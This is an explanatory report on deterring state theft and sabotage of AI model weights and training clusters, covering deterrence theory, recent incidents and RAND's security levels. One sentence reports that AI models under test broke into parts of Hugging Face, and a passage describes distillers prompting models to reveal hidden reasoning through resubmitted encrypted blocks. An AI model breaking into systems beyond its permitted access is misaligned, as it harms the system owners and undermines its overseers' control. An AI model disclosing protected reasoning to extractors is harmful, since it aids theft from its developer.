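# Deterring cyber attacks on AI training clusters and model weights

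## The assets at risk and when an attack is deterred

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rely on two assets that a hostile state might target. One is the training cluster, a group of linked AI chips in one or more data centres that are used together to train a model. The other is the file of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A state could copy the weights to obtain a rival's model, or damage the cluster to slow the rival down. Deterrence means persuading the state to do neither by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained.

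Strategists developed most of deterrence theory for nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and later writers adapted it to cyber attacks. Its application to AI is recent. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets came first in importance.

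### Training clusters and model weights

Each chip in a training cluster takes a share of the data, works out how the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should change to fit that share better, and swaps results with the other chips over a fast network. All the chips then apply the same update, and the process repeats for weeks or months. Because each update needs results from every chip, one faulty part can hold up all the others, so operators save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and restart from the last good one after a failure. The cluster also needs electricity, cooling, storage and scheduling software, and an attacker who cuts off any of these can stop a run without attacking the chips themselves.

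The weights are far easier to carry off than the training cluster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, which takes many fewer chips than training it.

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and are on average more capable than open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gekker and colleagues put the cost in the billions, presumably because they include all the research behind a model. A state that steals the weights avoids much of this cost and development time. It can use the model for military or intelligence purposes, and it need not keep the safeguards that the original developer maintains under legal, reputational and customer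 pressure.

Stolen weights have limited value. The thief still needs chips and engineers to use them, and they lose value as the developer moves on to better models. A state can also get a capable model by training its own, downloading an open-weight one, or using distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities without taking its weights. The benefit of a theft is therefore only what it adds over the best of these alternatives.

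Because a training cluster can't be physically stolen, a state would attack one to keep its owner from finishing something, most plausibly a model the attacker fears. That fear is the starting point of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### Theft, sabotage and prepositioning

Theft means copying weights or other secrets without permission. The owner's copy keeps working, so a theft can stay hidden for months or forever. Theft is also the hardest attack to undo. Punishment can make the thief regret it, but no court or counter-attack can reliably get back every copy the thief may have made. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the theft of weights by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios to test the US government's readiness. It warns that once a powerful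 system's weights are stolen, the government may be able to do much less about what follows.

Sabotage means damaging, delaying or corrupting a training run, its hardware or its supporting systems, usually to slow a rival down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the MAIM proposal as covering everything from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. The victim would notice a burning substation but might mistake a slight corruption of the training data for an engineering fault. Owners can replace hardware, and they can go back to a checkpoint if they know when the corruption began, but they can't recover the lost months, so the attack may still achieve its purpose.

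The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus that wrecked more than 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges and set back the country's enrichment programme. Most observers blame the United States and Israel. The political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that the centrifuges were not connected to the internet. Sophisticated attackers often reach such isolated systems through suppliers or people who already have access.

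Prepositioning means gaining hidden access to a system now to disrupt it later. It does no damage at first, but it gives the attacker the option to disrupt the system in a crisis or a war, as long as the access stays hidden. The victim can reverse it by finding and removing the implant, but may never be sure of having found everything.

Some states may want victims to find their malware. Nye asks whether Russia and China meant the malware that journalists have reported in the American power grid to be found, as a reminder of what they could do. He observes that states this capable often hide their malware better when they want to. He also notes that a defender who finds hostile code sometimes cannot tell whether its author meant to spy or to destroy. An AI company would have the same problem, because an implant on a cluster's storage system could be the first step in theft or sabotage. A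 government that had promised a mild response to one and a harsh response to the other would have to guess which was intended.

### The meaning of deterrence and its four routes

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment, and most later writing depends on this distinction. Denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail, hard to carry out or of little use if it succeeds. Punishment threatens the attacker with harm afterwards. Snyder was writing about ground forces that could deny the Soviet Union territory and nuclear bombers that could punish it for trying to take it. In *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Yamashita draws on Snyder's 1959 monograph to explain the trade-off. An attacker can be fairly sure that the defender will resist and can estimate the losses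 it would suffer. Punishment would hurt more, but the attacker has more reason to doubt that it will come, because a defender that punishes risks punishment in return.

That doubt is the problem of credibility. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), is the standard treatment. It separates threats that are persuasive in themselves from those that have to be made persuasive. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on their own beaches, nobody thought he had needed to recalculate first. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a policy decision, and an adversary could reasonably wonder beforehand whether Britain would make it. A government's threat to retaliate for a file stolen from a private company looks much more like the Polish case.

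Snyder also used the word "deterrence" more broadly than his two categories suggest. In a passage quoted in *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018), he applies it to any power to dissuade, whether by threatening sanctions or promising rewards, and it need not involve military force. Nye builds on this broad sense. He names four ways a state can keep others from harming it in cyberspace: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Purists would count only punishment, or punishment and denial, as deterrence, but Nye regards that as mainly a semantic question.

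In his account, governments can punish an attack through computer networks or with a cross-domain response, such as sanctions, indictments or armed force. Punishment depends on attribution, which means identifying who carried out or ordered the attack, with enough confidence to act on it.

Denial works even against an attacker whom nobody identifies. Nye counts resilience, the ability to recover quickly, as a form of denial, because an attack looks futile if the victim recovers in days. He suggests that Japan might have calculated differently in 1941 if it had understood how well the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor. Denial also works by using up the attacker's time and money. It stops crude attackers better than it stops the intelligence services of major powers, some of whose operations get through most defences. The research institute RAND therefore grades protection for weights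 by the attackers it is enough against, from SL1 for amateurs to SL5 for the top operations of leading states.

Entanglement discourages an attack because harm to the target would also harm the attacker. It requires neither good defences nor any threat. In one of Nye's examples, a Chinese attack that blacked out the American grid would damage the American economy and, through it, China's own. North Korea trades little with other countries, so it has much less to fear from such damage. For AI, the strength of this restraint depends partly on who uses the target and how concentrated the world's computing power is.

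Norms can deter attacks because a state that breaks a widely shared rule loses standing with others, even if nobody retaliates, as long as they know who did it. Nye doubts that governments can build a taboo around cyber weapons as such, because a single line of code may separate a weapon from an ordinary program. He thinks a taboo around certain targets is more promising, and cites an American proposal that states should not damage, in peacetime, critical infrastructure that serves the public. That description covers a power station but may not cover a private company's training cluster, at least until governments agree that it does. Norms protect weights even less, since Nye expects it to be hard to stigmatise planting code for espionage.

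### A condition for deterrence

All four routes change what an attacker expects to gain or lose, and one inequality can hold them together. Deterrence succeeds when

C + a·r·P + s·E > s·B

The right-hand side is the expected benefit of attacking, which is the benefit B times the chance of success s. The left-hand side is the attacker's expected loss. The attacker bears C, the cost of mounting the attack, whether or not it works. It suffers P, the harm from the victim's response, only if the victim attributes the attack (chance a) and then responds (chance r). It suffers E, the harm the attack does to the attacker itself, only if the attack succeeds. Better security lowers s or raises C. Threats of punishment rely on r and P, and entanglement relies on E. The reputational damage from breaking a norm belongs in P because it also depends on attribution.

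Yamashita gives a similar, earlier condition from Alexander George, p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, in which p is the chance of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it risks and B the benefit. Using a single probability assumes that the aggressor either meets retaliation or enjoys the benefit. That fits an invasion that the defender may repel, but it fits theft poorly, because a thief can be punished and still keep the weights. The condition here therefore gives success and punishment separate probabilities.

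The two cases below are illustrations. The numbers are invented, on an arbitrary scale where the benefit of success is 100.

| Term | Meaning | Theft of weights | Sabotage of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | chance of success | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | benefit if the attack succeeds | 100 | 100 |
| C | cost of attacking | 2 | 10 |
| a | chance of attribution | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| r | chance of a response once attributed | 0.3 | 0.8 |
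| P | cost of that response | 50 | 200 |
| E | harm to the attacker from its own success | 0 | 30 |
| s·B | expected benefit | 40 | 40 |
| C + a·r·P + s·E | expected cost | 14 | 118 |

In the theft case, the attacker expects to gain 40 and lose 14, so it goes ahead. Better security would deter the theft if it cut the chance of success below 0.14. To deter it through punishment alone, the punishment would have to do more than about 158 in damage to the attacker, over three times the assumed figure. Better attribution would achieve very little, because even if the victim identified the thief every time, the attacker's expected loss would rise only to 17. The weak point is the victim's willingness to respond. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of a response would have to exceed 0.95 to deter the theft.

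In the sabotage case, the attacker expects to gain 40 and lose 118, so deterrence succeeds by a wide margin. It would succeed even if the attack were certain to work, since the attacker would then expect to gain 100 and lose 136. It would fail if the chance of a response fell below 0.15. The difference between the cases comes mostly from the assumption that a victim responds more often and more harshly to destruction than to spying. That assumption seems reasonable, but it needs supporting evidence.

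### What the condition leaves out

Every term in the inequality is the attacker's estimate, which can be wrong. According to a research review published by NSI (2024), people deciding whether to break ordinary rules respond mostly to the risk of punishment they perceive, which often differs a good deal from the real risk. Suppose an AI company quietly improves its security until the true chance of a successful theft is 0.1, while a foreign service still believes it is 0.4. The service attacks and probably fails, so the company has defended itself but has not deterred the attack. Errors can also help the defender. Before the Second World War, the British feared that Germany would wipe out London at the outset of a war, an example that Nye takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis.

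The condition also leaves out what a state might lose by not attacking. A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may think it would lose most by doing nothing. In Nye's reading, the American embargo before Pearl Harbor led Japan's leaders to fear strangulation if they did not take a great risk. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND research saying that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Adding the loss that a successful attack would avert to B would account for the fear of falling behind. In the sabotage case, an averted loss above 195 would make the attack worthwhile, and a government that thought its survival was at stake could easily put the figure higher.

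States are collections of organisations, and Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk quite differently. An intelligence service that steals a model gets the credit, while exporters bear the sanctions. Leaders also have private interests. HCSS's *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021) considers the leader who starts a popular war to stay in office, regardless of its effect on the country. A threat against the national economy may therefore do little to deter the people who decide whether to attack.

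Finally, the inequality describes a single attack, but states deal with each other for decades. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from mutual restraint. If they play only once, they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would yield the highest economic growth. Repetition can change that, because a state that expects to face its rival again has a reason to hold back now.

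Repeated attempts can also help a thief. Suppose the service in the theft case makes up to three independent attempts, and the victim responds at most once to the whole campaign, with the same expected cost as before. To deter the theft, security must then reduce the chance of success per attempt to about 0.06, less than half the 0.14 that would deter a single attempt.

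## What has been done to AI laboratories and data centres so far

The public knows much more about some kinds of attack on AI companies than about others. Nobody disputes that drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, and a jury has heard the evidence against a Google engineer who copied the company's secrets. Claims that Chinese firms distil American models on a large scale come mostly from the American government and the companies affected. Weight theft and sabotage of training runs are the hardest to document, because attackers, and often victims, want to keep them secret.

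### Theft of model weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Intruders had, however, broken into leading AI companies' systems, including Microsoft's email systems.

A possible case followed in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. In the first, a criminal group seeking money took billing information and the credentials that let programs log in to other systems. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, reached those machines a day later and ran their own program on them. They took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data.

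It is unclear whether the attackers who breached Fireworks AI took any model weights. Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks, lists model weights among the data compromised in the second breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, mentions "partially created" AI models but connects them with the first breach. Both accounts are second-hand, and even if they are right, the loss was probably not a frontier model. Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, so the only weights worth stealing would be versions that customers had adapted. Neither report links either breach to a state.

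Many criminals seem more interested in using models than in stealing their files. Greig cites Google investigators on "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack and resell a company's paid access to AI models. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had themselves broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

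An earlier breach at OpenAI shows how much the public may be missing. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. The company told its staff and board that April but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. The public learned of the breach from press reports the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). Fireworks, by contrast, had customers to notify, and some of them published their own notices. Someone who steals an unreleased model's weights may not touch any customer data, so the theft could easily go undisclosed, as OpenAI's breach did at first.

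How strongly the lack of reported thefts suggests that none has happened therefore depends on how often thefts become public. If a successful theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public within a few years, three independent thefts would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the chance were four in five, they would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but for an intelligence service copying a file, it is probably closer to one in five than to four in five.

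### The Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company was committed by an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

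The documents Ding stole covered the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This knowledge of how to build and run a training cluster would probably stay useful for longer than the weights of any one model, because a company can apply it to every model it trains.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office.

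In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found that proof lacking and threw out the espionage convictions in August, but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge's order, which Mint quotes, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files, but some of the prosecution's most striking evidence dated from late 2023, when he promised in an application to a government talent programme to help China match international computing power.

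On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

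In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

Subject to the appeals, the case establishes that an insider stole valuable secrets while pursuing business in China, but not that the Chinese government ordered the theft or knew about it. It is also a discouraging example of deterrence by punishment. The authorities identified the thief beyond reasonable doubt, which they could rarely hope to do with a foreign hacker, but he was sentenced to less than a year in prison, and only after more than four years had passed since his first upload. The threat of up to ten years in prison on each trade-secret count had not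 deterred him.

### Distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is often legitimate, and researchers do it with their own models or with the owner's consent. The dispute is about companies that do it against the owner's terms of use.

The broadest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker charge than saying that the government directed the extraction, and the word "likely" weakens it further.

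According to the agencies, the firms got around American companies' ban on access from China through grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data.

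OpenAI has described one distillation campaign in more detail, and the Russian magazine Xakep summarises its account in *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). The campaign began with a few requests on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI recorded more than 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users, and it later found similar activity from 15,000 users' accounts. It stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI links the main group to people connected with Moonshot, but says some of the operators may have had no such connection.

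These users wanted the model's hidden reasoning, which it produces before an answer and which is useful for training another model. They prompted the models to repeat the reasoning in readable form. OpenAI says they did not break its encryption or enter its databases. Researchers had found a related weakness. Providers return this reasoning to users in encrypted blocks, and a user could pass a block to a weaker model from the same provider and get that model to print the contents. OpenAI says it has since stopped users from resubmitting blocks taken from other people's conversations.

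The agencies and OpenAI together make a strong case that large-scale distillation took place, but the details of the advisory deserve some caution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates do not fit as written. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. The accusers also have their own interests, since American AI companies compete with the firms they accuse.

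China rejects the broader charge that its progress depends on theft. In October its commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry was responding to the sanctions in the Ding case, not to the advisory.

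Distillation is a substitute for stealing weights because it also gives a rival some of a model's abilities for less than it would cost to develop them. A thief who takes the weights has the complete model, whereas a distiller has only the model's answers and must use them to train a model of its own. The distiller copies only the abilities that its prompts bring out, and it needs continued access to a service whose owner can detect it, block it or, as the agencies recommend, subtly alter the answers. Most distillers violate a contract rather than break into a computer, which makes it harder for a government to treat their conduct as an attack.

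Distillation lowers the benefit term in the condition for deterrence, because an attacker that has already distilled a model gains less by stealing its weights. In the earlier theft example, the weights were worth 100 to the attacker, a theft had a 0.4 chance of success and the expected cost was 14. Suppose that distillation already gives the attacker 60 of that 100. Stealing the weights now adds only 40, so the expected gain falls from 40 to 16, barely more than the cost. If distillation gave the attacker more than 65, theft would not be worth attempting. Conversely, an AI company that shuts out distillers without protecting its weights better may make theft more attractive.

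### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that the fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. The next day AWS said the objects were drones. They had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates, and another had damaged a site in Bahrain by striking nearby, according to an AWS post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

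The AWS post attributed the damage to the conflict in the Middle East. Fortune (2026) identified the drones as Iranian, and Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) described the damage as part of Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on the country.

The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. AWS expected a prolonged recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Customers lost banking, payment, ride-sharing and food-delivery services. Drone activity reportedly disrupted Amazon's operations in Bahrain again later in the month, although AWS did not list this as a new event on its public status page, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

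It is less certain that Iran was aiming at AI. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* treats the strikes as a sign of AI's importance to the American war effort and notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on AWS. But these were general-purpose cloud sites, and Iran was also hitting airports, ports and residential areas. The same article reports that Iran threatened data centres across the region. Iran later threatened the Stargate site, a huge AI computing campus planned for Abu Dhabi, where a strike would be a much clearer attack on AI.

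These strikes matter to a study of cyber attacks because a state that wants to disable a data centre can use drones instead of hacking. Even if good network security makes hacking unlikely to succeed, a drone may still get through, so a defender has to consider whichever method would work best for the attacker. This applies only to sabotage, since a drone cannot copy weights. A drone strike is much harder to deny than a cyber attack, so a state that wants to avoid open conflict has reason to prefer hacking even when drones would do more damage.

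American military power also did not keep Iran from hitting an American company's data centres. This is weak evidence about peacetime, because a threat deters only if the attacker can avoid the harm by holding back. The United States and Israel were already attacking Iran, so it would not obviously have avoided much harm by leaving Amazon's buildings alone, whereas a state at peace would have far more to lose.

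### Sabotage of training runs

None of these incidents involved a state sabotaging a training run through a computer network. But the Fireworks breach shows how an outsider might reach the systems needed to do so. Intruders who can run their own programs on a company's development machines might also be able to corrupt its data or code, if they have the skill. States have sought this kind of access elsewhere. American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, of gaining access to US critical infrastructure in preparation for possible attacks.

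A successful sabotage operation might never become public. The company would have to recognise the fault as sabotage, find the intruder and link the intruder to a state. Even then, it might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors and customers, or because the government asked it to.

### Reading the absence of known attacks

If no state has stolen a frontier model's weights or sabotaged a training run, fear of punishment is only one possible explanation. Strong defences are another, but they probably don't explain it on their own. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers, and some developers have made no public commitments on securing their weights. Good security may have stopped criminals and weaker intelligence services, but it is less likely to have stopped every attempt by the strongest states.

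States may also have had little need to attack. Distillation reduces what they would gain from stealing weights, and sabotage may seem pointless until a rival is close to building something they fear. A state that expects this to happen might quietly gain access now and wait to use it.

Chinese firms have run distillation campaigns, which have carried little risk of serious retaliation, while nobody has publicly caught China stealing a frontier model's weights. This pattern fits deterrence fairly well, but it would also appear if distillation were cheaper and easier than stealing weights, or if thefts had happened and stayed secret.

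The evidence is also lopsided, because a failure of deterrence may lead to an investigation and sometimes a trial, as in the Ding case, while a success leaves no attack to study. Outsiders cannot tell a state that was afraid to attack from one that never considered it. The most direct proof would be an internal government record showing that leaders thought an attack was feasible and worthwhile but rejected it because the victim might retaliate.

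## How security deters by making attacks fail

Deterrence by denial can change three terms in the condition for deterrence: the attacker's chance of success (s), the cost of mounting the attack (C) and the benefit if it succeeds (B).

To see what denial would have to achieve alone, suppose the attacker fears no punishment and suffers no harm from its own success. The attack is then not worth making if

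s < C / B

In the earlier theft example, the attack cost 2 and the weights were worth 100, so security would have to keep the chance of success below 2%. If the attack cost 10 instead, anything below 10% would be enough. If the weights were also worth only 50, the limit would rise to 20%. A company that can't build a nearly perfect defence may still deter a theft if the attack is expensive and the weights are only modestly valuable.

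### RAND's five security levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the skill and resources behind an operation, then worked out what a company would need to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
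|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
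| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from software flaws and stolen passwords to tampered equipment, break-ins and bribery. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight vectors were probably feasible only for the two classes of state attacker. A company could therefore stop criminals without defending against those eight, but a foreign intelligence service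 could still use them.

RAND stresses that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. An attacker who tries nine independent routes to the weights, each with a 5% chance of working, has a 37% chance of getting through at least once. Closing one route would only reduce that to 34%.

Layers of defence along the same route help much more, because the attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with a 50% chance of beating each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. Of these, only the eight-layer defence would meet the 2% limit in the example above. These figures assume that the layers are independent, but real layers seldom fully are, because one well-placed insider or compromised supplier may defeat several at once.

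The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations. That leaves a lot of uncertainty about how likely attacks are to succeed at the level that matters most for deterring states.

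### Plans for reaching SL3 and SL5

RAND meant its 2024 benchmarks as rough guides, and it judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's more detailed *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, adapted from a general catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 highly feasible attack vectors, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. A company's resistance to organised criminals and insiders therefore depends mostly on its budget and its willingness to act.

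RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for sites that run finished models and meet SL5, the highest security level. The design divides a site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as specified. According to RAND, operators could build such a site today with proven technology.

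This is possible now, when SL5 had seemed out of reach two years earlier, because the sites would have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and restricted physical access. Given these restrictions, RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The sites also protect a model only after training.

Training and research are harder to protect, because researchers keep changing their code and need to work closely with the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from an industry task force, proposes rules for this work. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion. All the work would take place on a network with no outside connection, and the weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that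 network, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run.

A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defense failed. It works because weights are much larger than a model's answers. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, and the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model is over 300 million times as large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than seven months to copy the whole file. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little good and badly disrupt legitimate work.

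The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published the requirements with the longest lead times first, because secure buildings and chips take years to design. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned.

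NIST's draft publication SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is broader and less demanding. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that are new or worse. For example, training across several sites gives attackers long-distance links to intercept, and shared hardware may let one customer read data that another has left in a chip's memory. Its remedies include checking every user and device continuously, logging requests to models and requiring human approval for critical actions.

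The NIST draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. Guo and Tomlinson say AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own. Their draft is groundwork for such a standard, and a company can't yet cite it as proof that its site would withstand a foreign state.

### The security of AI companies today

AI companies rarely say where they stand on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to estimate. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, thought that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 benchmark forbids (Thiergart 2025, *Security*, conference talk). About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.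 It credited Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

The same article describes several lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to selected users. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but under RAND's SL3 benchmark a company's suppliers should be as secure as the company itself. An overall rating of SL3 can hide weak points like this, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

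In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it expects its current measures to protect its model weights well against most attackers who try to steal them. It says it can't promise any particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but thinks its AI might be able to do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A model that capable would be especially worth stealing, and it could exist before the improvements are finished.

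Other companies have promised less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies, but the promised security may be far too weak to stop a state. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. The post predicted that companies would abandon their plans for strong security because of the expense.

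### Why SL5 slows research

SL5's main drawback is that it makes daily work slower and more restricted. Under the task force's draft, a researcher who wants to try an idea on the full model has to wait until the code has passed testing and someone has signed it. Staff need deep background checks to enter secure areas unescorted, and even then they work in pairs. Thiergart says American security clearances take too long for the industry, which employs many foreign researchers. She also thinks dividing information between teams as strictly as secret government programmes do would make research prohibitively slow.

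The rules may also limit how companies train models. Each weight enclave must sit in one building, and any transfer too large for its outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible. Drives carried by van can't replace the fast network that chips use to exchange updates. They suggest, as one option, that the sites work separately and exchange results once a day.

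In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and was running workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. RAND considers this part of the problem solvable now, but most research would remain outside the isolated environments.

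A company that adopts SL5 pays for all of this, while other people get much of the benefit. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that companies are likely to underinvest because they don't bear all the harm from a breach, which includes harm to national security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and SL5 would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 5%. SL5 would then save the company $0.7 billion on average and society as a whole $3.5 billion. If it cost $1.5 billion in delays and construction, the company would lose money by adopting it, even though society would gain $2 billion.

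Competition further weakens the incentive. A company that releases a new model three months late may immediately lose customers to a domestic rival, whereas a foreign intelligence service that steals the model may never sell anything to those customers. If all the leading companies adopted SL5 together, none would fall behind the others, but they might still fall behind companies abroad.

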